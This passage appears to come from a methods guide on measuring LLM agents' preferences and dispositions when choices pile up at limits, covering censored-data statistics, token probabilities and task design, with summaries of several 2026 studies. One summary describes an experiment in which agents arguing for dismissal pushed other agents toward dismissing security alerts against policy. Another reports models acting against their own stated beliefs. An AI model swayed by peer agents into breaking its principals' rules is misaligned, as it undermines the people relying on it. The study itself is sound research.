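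This model can produce a pile-up without latent amounts beyond the limit. Suppose an agent can contribute any whole number of tokens from 0 to 10, and each extra token adds 1 to βV. It will contribute 10 tokens in 63% of runs, 9 in 23% and 8 in 9%. Doubling the payoffs, so that each token adds 2, raises the share at 10 to 86%. A Tobit model would attribute the pile-up to latent amounts above 10, but in this model 10 is the agent's best available choice and its lower contributions are small mistakes.

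Doubling the precision has the same effect as doubling the values, because the formula contains only their product. Choices alone therefore can't determine the scale of the values. Researchers have to set the scale by convention, such as by fixing β at 1, and can then interpret only the ratios between values.

A more troublesome confusion arises when choices are nearly deterministic. Suppose the budget agent may spend either everything or nothing, and the probability that it spends everything is

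1 / (1 + e^(−k(w − P)))

where k is its precision per dollar of reserve. At P = 1, an agent with w = 1.1 and k = 50 spends everything in 99.3% of runs. So does an agent with w = 11 and k = 0.5. The first barely prefers spending but hardly ever errs. The second strongly prefers spending but responds only weakly to differences in value. At P = 2, the first almost never spends and the second does so in 98.9% of runs. Further runs at P = 1, however many, wouldn't have separated them.

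Even a range of prices may not determine k. If the agent spends everything in every run at 1.4 and nothing in every run at 1.6, the likelihood keeps rising as k increases, so the software finds no best value. It may stop at a very large number, but that number doesn't measure the strength of the agent's preference. We can conclude only that w lies between 1.4 and 1.6 and that k is large. If the agent instead spends everything in 73% of runs at 1.4 and 27% at 1.6, those percentages give a w of 1.5 and a k of about 10.

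### Estimating preferences and errors together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a logit model to recover preferences from games. An LLM plays against a scripted partner whose rule appears in the prompt. A game lasts one to five rounds, and in each round both players receive 10 tokens and choose a whole number from 0 to 10.

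- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution that benefits both players.
- In the collective-risk game, the players may lose some of what they keep if their contributions fall short of a threshold.
- In the common-pool game, the number is how much effort each player puts into extracting a shared resource, which can collapse.

The choices also change an environmental score, which the software never converts into tokens. The researchers assume that a model values an outcome as

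U = m[(1 − t)X + tY] − q|X − Y| + vE

Here X is the model's own earnings, Y its partner's and E the environmental score. The weight on money is m, and the weight on the environment is v. The share of m placed on the partner's earnings is t, so a purely selfish player has a t of 0. A positive q represents a dislike of inequality, and a negative q a liking for it. To fix the scale, the researchers require m, v and the absolute value of q to add up to 1.

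If we ignore inequality and the environment, the utility function is linear, so a switch between limits gives bounds on t. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. The contributor loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8, so contributing is worthwhile only if t is above 1/3. If the contributor gets back 0.9 instead, the threshold falls to 1/9. In a single round, a model that gives 0 in the first case and 10 in the second has a t between 0.11 and 0.33. The inequality term can produce interior choices, because a player that dislikes inequality may stop contributing once the two payoffs are equal.

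The researchers created 500 scenarios for each game, varying the returns, starting wealth, environmental stakes and partner rules. In some public goods games, contributions harm the environment, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment favour opposite choices. Without such cases, the researchers couldn't tell these motives apart.

A player may also contribute little because it plans poorly. The model therefore has five parameters for behaviour: how precise the player's choices are, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last choice, and how often it chooses at random. The researchers estimate these together with the preferences. They use Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a *prior*, an initial distribution of plausible values. Their priors favour precise choices and full planning, so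 where the data can't distinguish a preference from an error, the estimates will lean towards a preference.

The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. For comparison, they estimated the same preferences from 15 sets of one-off choices, ten of them established instruments from economics and psychology. Some were *price lists*, in which a model chooses repeatedly between tokens for itself and a donation to an environmental cause while the number of tokens changes. A model that chooses a donation of 10 tokens over 6 tokens for itself, but not over 8, values a donated token at between 0.6 and 0.8 of a token for itself.

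The two methods gave different results. In the one-off choices, all three models without a persona valued the partner's money about as much as their own. In the games, t was close to zero and the models gave the environment much less weight. The researchers then used the parameters from the one-off choices to predict the final round of each game, where no later rounds remain to plan for. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in every game, so trouble with long-term planning can't fully explain the difference.

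Partners still did fairly well in the collective-risk and common-pool games. A selfish player may have good reason to prevent a shared loss or avoid exhausting a resource, and its partner benefits too. An evaluator who looked only at the partner's earnings could mistake this self-interest for generosity.

The researchers also gave the models personas with specified priorities. Across 23 personas, the correlation between the intended and estimated weights ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and was 0.83 in the one-off choices. The method distinguished extreme personas better than moderate ones. In the games, the average estimate was 0.47 for personas meant to put a third of their weight on money and 0.48 for those meant to put half on it, though these averages combine personas that also differed in other ways. A persona that was supposed to care only about the environment had an estimated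 v of 0.88 in the public goods game, 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

Tests of prediction give the estimates some support. The joint model predicted choices in held-out scenarios better than versions that assumed the intended preferences or error-free planning. When the researchers applied the parameters from one game unchanged to another, these usually predicted the models' choices at least as accurately as an ideal planner with the persona's intended preferences. The joint model had a larger advantage on probability-based scores, but this is weaker evidence because the ideal planner gives almost no probability to anything except its top-ranked choice. The researchers tested only one wording of each persona and game, and they acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors.

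### The costs implied by medical decisions

In a diagnosis, the probability of illness can play the role that a price plays in a purchase. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked LLMs to judge a patient ill or healthy, or to defer the decision, in cases concerning heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They wanted to recover each model's *loss function*, which here consists of the penalties for a false positive (F), a false negative (N) and a deferral (D).

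If the probability of illness is p, the expected cost of each decision is

- F(1 − p) for "ill";
- Np for "healthy";
- D for deferring.

A model that minimises expected loss will defer when p is between D/N and 1 − D/F. Suppose it switches from "healthy" to deferring at p = 0.1, and from deferring to "ill" at p = 0.6. Then D equals both 0.1N and 0.4F, so the model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers fitted a logit model with the precision fixed at 1, so they report only ratios such as N/F and D/F.

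This calculation requires the model's own belief about p, because different costs could explain the same decision under different beliefs. The researchers therefore asked the model for that probability separately. When they added noise that moved the stated probabilities by about 10% on average, the median cost ratios for the basic prompt changed by no more than 2.5%.

Some models deferred almost every time, which is the same pile-up problem with three options instead of a range of amounts. If a model defers at every probability from 0.05 to 0.95, it must treat deferring as at most a twentieth as bad as either error. The data don't set a lower bound on D/F, and N/F could be almost anything. In several cases, the estimates of D/F did cluster near zero.

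Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state their costs, both in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often the models' decisions matched those implied by each set of costs and the models' stated probabilities. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own probability in the prompt and re-estimated the costs from the new decisions.

| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per patient | Estimated costs | Estimated costs, own probability in prompt |
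|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The stated costs predicted the models' decisions poorly, and they often overstated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. But the comparison favours the estimated costs, since the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions. A model that nearly always defers is also easy to match, because any very low deferral cost predicts that behaviour.

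When the prompt specified the costs to use, the implied ratios usually moved in the right direction. Some moved too little, some moved too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the target most often, and DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often.

Supplying a probability also changed the implied costs, even when it was only the model's own earlier estimate. The models became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. When the researchers supplied the true probability, they could predict the effect on each model's losses only by allowing its costs to change along with its beliefs. Their predictions correlated with the actual effects at −0.26 when they held the costs fixed and at 0.75 when they estimated the costs from the new decisions, though using those decisions made the prediction easier. An estimated cost ratio therefore applies to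 a model under a particular prompt, and may not hold if even one number is added to that prompt.

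## What can be said when every run is at the limit

Suppose a new version of the budget agent spends exactly 100% of its budget in each of 20 independent runs. The runs include no interior choices, so the evaluator can't determine the shape of a curve, and they use only one set of prices, so the evaluator can't infer a preference from a switch in the agent's choices. The evaluator can still put a lower bound on how often the agent chooses the cap. Learning more without changing the task requires a different kind of data, such as the probabilities behind the agent's choices.

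### A likelihood with no maximum

If the choices are censored, only one part of the Tobit likelihood remains:

L(μ, σ) = [1 − Φ((100 − μ)/σ)]^20

With σ fixed at 30, this probability is about one in a million for a latent mean of 100. It rises to 0.03 for a mean of 130, 0.38 for 150 and 0.99 for 200, then approaches 1 without reaching it. There is no best estimate, because for any latent mean, a higher one fits at least as well. Software may still stop at a very large value, as it can when estimating the precision of an agent that never errs.

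The standard deviation can't be estimated either. A latent mean of 101 with a standard deviation of 0.1 fits the data almost perfectly, and so does a mean of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, because the likelihood depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from the cap. More runs with the same result wouldn't help, because even with 20,000 choices of 100, the likelihood never falls as the mean moves further above the cap.

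The same thing happens to a regression coefficient when every run in one condition is at the limit. If the original agent chose 100 in 37% of its runs without an instruction and in every run with it, the instruction's estimated effect on the latent mean is infinite.

### The bound that 20 runs support

An agent that chooses the cap with probability p will do so in all of 20 independent runs with probability p^20. If p were 0.80, that would happen about 1% of the time, so the record would be surprising. The lowest value of p that keeps the chance at 5% or more is

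p = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent chooses the cap with a probability of at least 0.86. This bound doesn't assume latent values or a normal distribution, and it holds whether the choices are censored or the agent prefers 100.

Adding the normal model turns the bound into a statement about the latent mean. Since Φ(1.08) is about 0.86, the latent mean must lie at least 1.08 standard deviations above the cap. The bound rises slowly as perfect records get longer:

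| Runs, all at the limit | Probability of choosing the limit is at least | Latent mean is above the limit by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.12 standard deviations |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 2.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 3.43 |

To express the second bound in points, the evaluator needs a standard deviation from another source. If it is 30, the latent mean is at least 132.5. If it is 5, the mean is at least 105.4. The evaluator could take the 30 from the agent's runs without the instruction, in which case the instruction raised the latent mean by at least 42 points (132.5 minus 90, ignoring the uncertainty in the 90 and the 30). But that assumes the instruction did not change the spread, and an instruction strong enough to send every run to the cap may well have changed it.

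Without assuming a normal curve, the record still implies that at least 86% of latent values are at or above 100, so the latent median is too, but the latent mean could be lower. For example, an agent that would spend 105 in 90% of runs and nothing in the rest has a latent mean of 94.5, yet it would choose 100 in all 20 runs about 12% of the time.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 20 runs consist of four wordings with five runs each, and the wording almost entirely determines the choice, the evaluator has about four independent observations, and the bound falls from 0.86 to 0.47. Twenty runs of one wording support the 0.86 bound, but only for that wording and temperature.

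### Two agents with the same record

A second agent that also chooses 100 in 20 of 20 runs has the same likelihood curve as the first. Any method that uses only the choices must give the two agents the same estimate, the same bound and the same rank, even if, without the limit, one would have spent 110 and the other 500.

In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, both scales ranked the most able simulated test-takers poorly because of ties like this. As perfect scores became common, the number of different estimates within the top fifth fell from 369 to 43 on the standard scale and from 368 to 43 on the bounded one. Everyone with a perfect score has the same pattern of answers, so any scale must give them the same value.

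Ranking agents by their bounds instead can mislead, because the bound also depends on the number of runs. An agent with 100 choices out of 100 at the limit has a bound of 0.970, compared with 0.861 for an agent with 20 out of 20, and the only difference between them may be that the evaluator ran the first one more times.

A perfect record is also not clearly better than a nearly perfect one. Suppose one agent chooses the cap in all 20 of its runs and another in 19 of 20. If the two agents were identical, the single miss would have been equally likely to come from either. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, the second agent would have to miss the cap in five of its 20 runs for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

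Ranking agents by how often they choose the cap can put their latent means in the wrong order if their spreads differ.

### What a prior adds

When every run is at the limit, Bayesian methods can still give an estimate, but much of it comes from the prior. Suppose the evaluator knows that the standard deviation is 30 and starts with a normal prior centred on 100 for the latent mean. The table shows the result for three widths of that prior when all 20 runs choose 100.

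| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated latent mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 157 | 133 to 184 |
| 60 | 184 | 144 to 242 |
| 300 | 376 | 171 to 708 |

The upper end of the interval depends almost entirely on the prior, because choices of 100 are no evidence against a very high latent mean. The lower end depends less on the prior, because the runs are evidence against low values. A completely flat prior, which some analysts choose to avoid influencing the result, gives no usable answer. The likelihood stays close to 1 for all very high latent means, so the area under the curve is infinite and the curve can't be converted into probabilities.

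Real test scores show the same dependence. *An Anchored Logistic Family* reanalyses a five-question section of the American law school admission test, which 298 of 1,000 people answered perfectly. On its scale, 0 stands for no mastery and 1 for full mastery. Maximum likelihood put all 298 at 1.00, while the Bayesian distribution had its peak at 0.75 and its average at 0.67. On the standard scale, the maximum likelihood estimate for a perfect score is infinite, so readers can at least see that something has gone wrong. An estimate of 1.00 looks like a finding of complete mastery, but according to the same study, those answers are consistent with any value above about 0.5.

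A prior can also make estimates worse. In another of the study's simulations, a very able group took the whole test, and the researchers estimated each person's expected share of correct answers. The plain observed share had a typical error of 0.054. The two model-based estimates had larger errors, 0.068 and 0.094, because their priors pulled strong candidates towards an average that didn't apply to them. An evaluator who builds a prior from older, more cautious agents could make the same mistake with a bolder new agent.

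### How to report it

A report of these 20 runs might read: "The agent chose the cap in 20 of 20 independent runs of this prompt at temperature 1. Its probability of doing so is at least 0.86 (one-sided 95% bound). If latent values are normally distributed, their mean is at least 1.08 standard deviations above the cap, and these runs set no upper limit on it." This is better than the usual summary, an average of 100 with a standard error of zero, which makes it look as if the agent's behavior is known exactly.

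In a chart, an arrow pointing upwards from the bound represents the result more accurately than a dot at 100. If the evaluator uses a prior, the report should state it and show the estimate under at least one other prior. Agents with perfect records should appear as tied. Leaving them out would remove the boldest agents from the comparison, and entering 132.5 as an estimate would treat a minimum as a typical value.

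Someone who has to break the tie can raise the cap or vary the payoffs, as described earlier. When neither is possible, the model's output may contain information that the sampled choices don't show.

### Token probabilities

Software generates an LLM's text by drawing each token, a word or part of a word, according to its probability. If an agent chooses 100 in each of twenty runs, its probability of choosing 100 could be 0.90 or 0.9999. The evaluator can tell which if the software records the probability.

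Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, built their measurements on this. They studied groups of 12 agents, all running on the model Llama-3.1-8B, that decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. For each decision, the researchers took the ten most probable tokens at the point where the answer begins. They added up the probabilities of the tokens that matched each answer, counting a fragment of at least three letters as a match, and calculated

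probability of dismissing = dismiss total / (dismiss total + escalate total)

In one test, a written policy forbade dismissing an alert when an audit record was missing. The agents' average probability of dismissing such an alert was 1.1%. The researchers then replaced six of the agents with ones that always dismissed the alert without giving a reason, and the other agents' average was still 1.1%. When the six also argued for dismissal, the others' average rose to 4.9%. Sampling choices could easily have missed this increase, since 20 independent decisions would contain no dismissals 80% of the time at a rate of 1.1% and 37% of the time at 4.9%.

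For an amount of money, the software would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways of writing each number. This would be worth doing because the result includes interior amounts that 20 runs rarely produce. Suppose the budget agent gives 100 a probability of 0.97 and spreads the other 0.03 over amounts that average 90. The hand solution for the Tobit model then works again and gives a standard deviation of about 26 and a latent mean of about 149. If the other amounts average 96, the estimates are about 10 and 119. But these estimates extrapolate from only 3% of the distribution, and in an LLM that 3% may consist of odd answers that have little to do with how boldly it spends.

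A token probability measures how likely the model is to give an answer to one exact prompt, which is different from the model's estimate of how likely an event is. Toney and Wails draw this distinction in *Certain but not Probable?* for questions about chance, where one might expect the two to match. For example, a model that puts 95% of its probability on "heads" doesn't necessarily estimate that the coin is biased.

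Researchers can lose information again when they summarise these probabilities. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measures agreement with a statement from the token probabilities of seven answers, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and averages them into a score between 0 and 1. A model divided equally between the two extremes scores 0.5, the same as one that is certain to answer "neutral". The experiment's log records all seven probabilities, so an analyst can tell these cases apart.

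There are several situations in which token probabilities are unavailable or don't help:

- The provider may not supply them. Many commercial services return only text.
- The software may not recognise the answer. Magistrali and Shani excluded one model, Mistral-7B, because it split the answer labels into fragments that their matching rule couldn't handle.
- The probabilities may themselves be at the limit. Across six alerts with increasingly strong evidence for dismissal, two Qwen models gave probabilities of about 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Phi-4 gave nearly the same.
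- The model may reason before it answers. Once it has written that it should spend everything, the probability of "100" will be close to 1, whatever it was at the start. The evaluator would have to average over many separate chains of reasoning, which brings back the need for many runs. Magistrali and Shani avoided this by having the model answer first and explain afterwards.

Small technical details also matter more near a limit. For Gemma-3-4B, reversing the order of the two options raised the probability of dismissal from 0 to 0.92 for one alert and from 0 to 1 for another. On one serving system, identical requests gave probabilities that differed by up to 0.04 until Magistrali and Shani turned off a feature that reuses earlier calculations. That difference is as large as the effect of the attackers' arguments, though the largest differences may have come from less one-sided decisions.

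### Asking the agent for a probability of acting

If the provider doesn't supply token probabilities, the evaluator can ask the agent to state a probability. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) did this in simulated bank runs with 15 depositors, all using the same LLM, over 12 rounds. Each depositor reported its probability of withdrawing its money as a whole-number percentage, and the software used that probability to choose at random between withdrawing and staying.

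For four of the seven models, the bank failed in all five runs of the basic version, so a count of failures can't distinguish between them. The reported probabilities are more informative. In the basic version, their average rose towards 53% over the rounds. When depositors could form a coalition and promise to stay, the probability among those who hadn't promised remained near 20%.

This number measures the policy that an agent states when asked for one. In the experiment, that policy was also the agent's real decision, because the software acted on it. The agent might act differently if asked simply to stay or withdraw. Fu and colleagues list a version with direct choices as a further check but don't report results for it.

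An evaluator who has both an agent's reported probabilities and its actual choices can use the one-sided bound to test whether they match. If an agent reports a 90% chance of spending everything and does so in 20 of 20 separate runs, its report is consistent enough with its choices, since a true 90% chance would give this result 12% of the time. If it reports 70%, the probability of the same result is less than one in a thousand, and the report is a poor guide to its choices.

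Reported probabilities can also cluster at a limit, since a confident agent may answer 100 every time. Software can also create false zeros. When Fu and colleagues' software couldn't read a reply, it recorded the probability as zero, which is also what a perfectly calm depositor would answer in the bank run. They logged these defaults, so an analyst can separate them from real zeros. Asking for probabilities also fails if the agent can't or won't give a number, and old records can't be analyzed this way if nobody asked for one.

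### When actions move and stated probabilities don't

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, gives a reason not to treat every stated probability as a less extreme version of the model's choice. He asked 12 LLMs questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The model could give the client a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when the prompt also contained a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

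The models' stated probabilities hardly changed. The average distance from 50% was 4.7 points with the bare question and 7.7 with the full panel. An evaluator who tracked only those probabilities would have missed a change of about 48 points in what the models did.

But these probabilities were about the share price, not about whether the model would answer. A model can put the odds for the price near 50-50 in both conditions and still become much more willing to give the client a forecast. The result doesn't show that the bank depositors' reports were wrong, because those reports described the agents' own actions. The same mistake with the budget agent would be to ask it how likely a purchase is to pay off and treat the answer as a measure of how readily it spends.

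Another self-report, the models' rating of their own predictive edge, did change with their behaviour. In a smaller experiment with seven of the models, Aggarwal increased the number of indicators from zero to two, four and seven. The share of answers rose from 0% to 5%, 32% and 50%, and the rating rose from 2.0 to 3.1, 9.2 and 14.1. In a test of six open-weight models, the rating was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one in 89% of pairs. So self-reports can contain information that the choices don't, if the evaluator asks about the right thing.

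Other experiments also find only a loose link between what a model states and what it does. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs with their moves in games where players lack some of the information. Qwen's and Mistral's moves fitted their stated beliefs more often than chance would predict, by 19 and 17 percentage points respectively, but OLMo's did not. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model moving through a simulated grid sometimes correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

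In an experiment by Aggarwal with 72 prompts per model, four of the 12 models never answered and one always did. Three quarters of the replies from one of the four, Qwen3.7-plus, were unreadable, and Aggarwal counted each of them as not answering. A one-sided bound on that model's willingness to answer would mostly have reflected whether the parser could read its replies. The 72 prompts also covered only 24 events, each shown in three versions. For a model that made the same choice on every prompt, with every reply readable, treating the events rather than the prompts as the independent units reduces the lower bound on the rate of that choice from 0.96 to 0.88.

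Asking for an extra signal can also change the choice. When Aggarwal told the models to judge, before acting, whether a question was knowable, they classified 90% of the full-panel questions as unpredictable, and the share they answered fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. If an evaluator asks the budget agent how likely it is to empty the account and then lets it choose in the same conversation, the agent may choose more carefully than it would for users. Collecting the reports and the choices in separate runs avoids this.

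## Designing tasks that keep choices off the limits

When an agent always chooses the limit, changing the task is often more useful than collecting more runs. The evaluator can design one in which agents with different dispositions have reason to choose different amounts, all of them inside the range. The order of the steps matters:

1. State the disposition as a quantity, so that it is clear what a stronger or weaker version of it would choose.
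2. Choose payoffs for which different strengths of the disposition imply different interior choices.
3. Pilot the task on a small number of runs.
4. Adjust the task if choices still pile up, and pilot it again.
5. Fix everything, then start the main runs.

### Payoffs with a best choice inside the range

Suppose the disposition is generosity. Let h be the value an agent places on a token another player earns, relative to a token the agent earns itself. A selfish agent has h = 0, and an agent that cares about everyone equally has h = 1.

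A linear public goods game reveals very little about h. In the version used by Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, each of four players has 20 credits, and every credit contributed pays 0.4 credits to each player. (Players can also pay to punish one another, which this calculation ignores.) Contributing one more credit costs the contributor a net 0.6 and earns the other three 1.2 between them, so its value to the agent is

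−0.6 + 1.2h

This expression doesn't depend on how many credits the agent has already contributed, so the twentieth credit is worth contributing whenever the first is. The agent should therefore give 0 when h is below 0.5 and 20 when it is above, and agents with an h of 0.1 and 0.4 look identical. We can infer at most an upper limit on the generosity of the reasoning models that chose 0 in a similar game.

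*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a common-pool game that avoids this problem. Each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. If the group takes X tokens, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, so each token a player takes lowers the reward per token for all four.

Suppose the prompt says that the other three players will take 12 tokens each. If the agent takes x, a token pays 1.4 − 0.025x. One more token earns the agent that amount, but it also lowers the reward by 0.025 on each of the x tokens the agent already has and on each of the others' 36. Its value to the agent is therefore

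1.4 − 0.05x − 0.9h

This value falls as x rises, so the agent should stop taking tokens when the value reaches zero, at x = 28 − 18h. A selfish agent takes 28 tokens, an impartial one takes 10, and each level of generosity in between leads to a different amount.

In the original game, the players don't know what the others will do. If all four are selfish and predict one another correctly, each takes about 18.4 tokens. If all four care equally about everyone, each takes about 11.5, which gives the group its highest total. The best choice then depends on the agent's expectations as well as its generosity:

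| Value placed on others' tokens (h) | Contribution in the linear game | Tokens taken if the others take 12 each | Tokens taken if the others take 18 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 23.5 | 12.25 |
| 0.5 | any amount | 19 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 14.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that takes 19 tokens might be selfish and expect the others to take 18 each, or it might be fairly generous and expect them to take 12. The most generous agents also take zero, the lower limit, when they expect the others to be greedy. Stating the others' choices in the prompt prevents both problems.

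A task whose best choice lies inside the range still won't distinguish selfish agents from generous ones if the same choice is best for both. In a second game in the same study, four players each contribute up to 30 tokens and lose their contributions unless the total reaches 60. An agent that expects the others to give 15 each has good reason to give 15 too, whether it is selfish or generous.

Allowing only a few amounts can also make choices cluster at the limits again. Montero-Porras and colleagues repeated both games, allowing only 0, 15 and 30. In the common-pool game, if the others take 12 tokens each, an agent does best by choosing the permitted amount nearest its ideal. Agents with an h below about 0.31 would take the maximum of 30, and those with an h from there up to 1.14 would take 15.

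The same approach works for the budget agent. Let w again be the value it places on a dollar spent, measured in dollars of reserve. If all purchases are equally useful, the agent should spend everything whenever w is above 1. Suppose instead that their usefulness declines steadily, from twice the normal value for the first dollar to nothing for the hundredth. After the agent has spent s dollars, one more is worth w(2 − s/50) − 1, so the best amount is

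s = 100 − 50/w

This gives 50 for a w of 1, 75 for 2 and 87.5 for 4. If a pilot shows that most agents choose around 90, the evaluator can pay a bonus on the reserve. When each dollar spent reduces the reserve by P dollars, the best amount becomes 100 − 50P/w. At P = 4, an agent with a w of 4 should spend 50 and one with a w of 8 should spend 75. Without the bonus they should spend about 88 and 94, which are much harder to tell apart.

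### Piloting the task and then fixing it

Liu and colleagues build simulations in which LLM agents play households or members of a group, then test whether adding one sentence to every agent's profile changes what the group does. Before the first run, they write down which settings they may vary, in what order, and how much room the outcome must have to rise or fall. They then vary one setting at a time and keep the simplest version that leaves that much room.

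During this stage they don't run any of the sentences they plan to test. Otherwise they might unintentionally settle on the version of the task in which a favoured sentence works best.

One simulation modelled families moving out of a neighbourhood of 32 homes. When households could take any number of actions in each period, they mostly talked and carried on with their routines, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six pilot runs. When each household had to pick one action, such decisions appeared in all six. The researchers also found from the logs that the software had failed to carry out some decisions to move, an error they might otherwise have mistaken for a tendency to stay. They fixed it, repeated the affected runs, and collected new baseline runs for the main experiment.

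The pilot should use the same interface as the main runs, including any pre-filled number. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested six pre-filled amounts in the common-pool game with seven LLMs. On average, the models chose each amount more often when it was pre-filled. The effect depended heavily on wording, and the same model could follow the number under one phrasing and nearly ignore it under another. Pre-filling 100 could therefore create a cluster of choices at 100 that has little to do with the agent's spending preferences.

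They measured this with token probabilities, which can also make a pilot cheaper. If a model writes "23" as two tokens, they multiply the probability that the first digit is 2 by the probability that 3 follows it. Some of their analyses exclude cases where the answers they can observe cover less than 90% of the probability. An evaluator looking for pile-ups should be wary of that rule, because it is more likely to exclude cases where a model spreads its choices over many amounts.

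### Admitting only models with room to change

In their public goods simulation, Liu and colleagues measured the share of decisions in which a player contributed anything. An instruction to maximise final earnings left contributions near zero, so adding a sentence to the prompt could not have lowered them much. The researchers replaced it with a neutral instruction to decide how to use the credits, and then included only the four LLMs whose baseline could rise or fall.

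Players contributed in 84.8% of baseline decisions, so the share still had much less room to rise than to fall. A sentence could raise it by at most 15.2 percentage points but could lower it by 84.8. A sentence about matching what others are likely to contribute raised it by 12.0 points, almost four fifths of the available room. A sentence about taking the option that leaves the most credits lowered it by 78.6 points. The second effect appears more than six times as strong as the first, but the first sentence could not have raised the share much further.

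A sentence about disliking ending up with less than the others changed the share of decisions with a contribution by only 0.4 points but raised the average contribution by 1.26 credits, possibly because the amounts had more room to rise. Recording only whether an agent contributed would have hidden that increase.

Results from models screened this way apply only to the models that passed, and a model dropped because it never contributes may be the one that worries people most. Suppose an evaluator screens ten models and drops four because they always spend their whole budget. If an instruction lowers spending by 12 points in the other six and would not have changed spending in the four that were dropped, the average effect over all ten is 7.2 points. Readers who see only the results for the six will overestimate how useful the instruction is.

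Changing the instruction until models pass also changes what the evaluation measures. Many companies will tell their agents to maximise something, and an evaluation that uses the neutral instruction doesn't cover those agents. The evaluator should at least list every model screened. For each rejected model, the report can give the number of runs at each limit and the one-sided bound that follows from it.

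### Questions near the switching point

Some dispositions are easier to measure with either-or questions than with amounts. As with the switching price for spending, the evaluator looks for the point where the answers change. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measures patience this way, by having an LLM choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. For a one-year delay, the later sum runs from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. The researchers also test delays of one month, six months and five years. They ask each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time.

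They then find the annual interest rate that best fits the choices. Among 16 LLMs released in 2024 and 2025, the rate ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a list of offers also has limits. The largest one-year offer, $120, corresponds to a rate of about 18%, so an agent that requires 25% would refuse every offer on that list.

A second test checks whether the LLM can do the task. The prompt specifies an interest rate, and the researchers ask about the four sums closest to the point where the two options are equally good. At a rate of 10%, that point is $110.52, so the questions use $109, $110, $111 and $112. Almost any model would get $101 and $120 right, so those questions would be a poor test of its competence.

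The same reasoning applies to measuring an unknown preference. In the logit model, the information a question gives about the switching point is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two answers. This is 0.25 at the switching point, where the agent is equally likely to give either answer, and 0.007 when the agent gives the same answer 99.3% of the time. One run of the first question therefore gives about as much information as 36 runs of the second.

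The evaluator doesn't know the switching point in advance, but can use each answer to choose the next question. Here is a short sequence for the one-year delay:

| Question | Offer in a year | Choice | The switching point is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110 | $100 now | above $110 |
| 2 | $115 | Wait | between $110 and $115 |
| 3 | $112 | Wait | between $110 and $112 |
| 4 | $111 | $100 now | between $111 and $112 |

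Four questions put the agent's interest rate between 10.4% and 11.3%. Asking about all 20 sums would have given the same answer.

One unusual reply can send this search in the wrong direction, so it is safer to ask each question several times and use the majority answer. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time, the majority of five runs will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Near the switching point, the majority answer is closer to random, but a mistake there changes the estimate only slightly.

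To learn how precise the agent's choices are, the evaluator also needs questions a little to either side of the point where the agent accepts half the time, such as offers it accepts in about a fifth and four fifths of runs. Each question should start a fresh conversation, because an agent that remembers refusing $110 and then sees $115 may learn that refusing leads to higher offers. In an adaptive test, the evaluator can't fix the questions before the main runs, but can fix the rule for choosing them and when to stop.

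Results in another *EconEvals* test still cluster at the limits of their range. The LLM assigns four workers to tasks over 30 periods and is told both to maximise revenue and to keep the workers' pay equal. Equal pay costs about 30% of revenue. The score runs from 0 for favouring equality to 1 for favouring revenue, and the formula sets any result outside that range to the nearer limit.

Seven of the 16 models averaged 0.07 or less. GPT-4.1 scored 0.00 with a "reliability" (1 minus the standard deviation of its scores) of 0.99. But the limit shrinks that standard deviation, as it did for the bolder budget agents. A model that would give up 35% of revenue for equal pay and one that would give up 90% could both score 0.00. Fish and colleagues could separate them by raising the cost of equality in steps. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but its runs all scored below 0.4 or above 0.8.

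### A model in which too much and too little both fail

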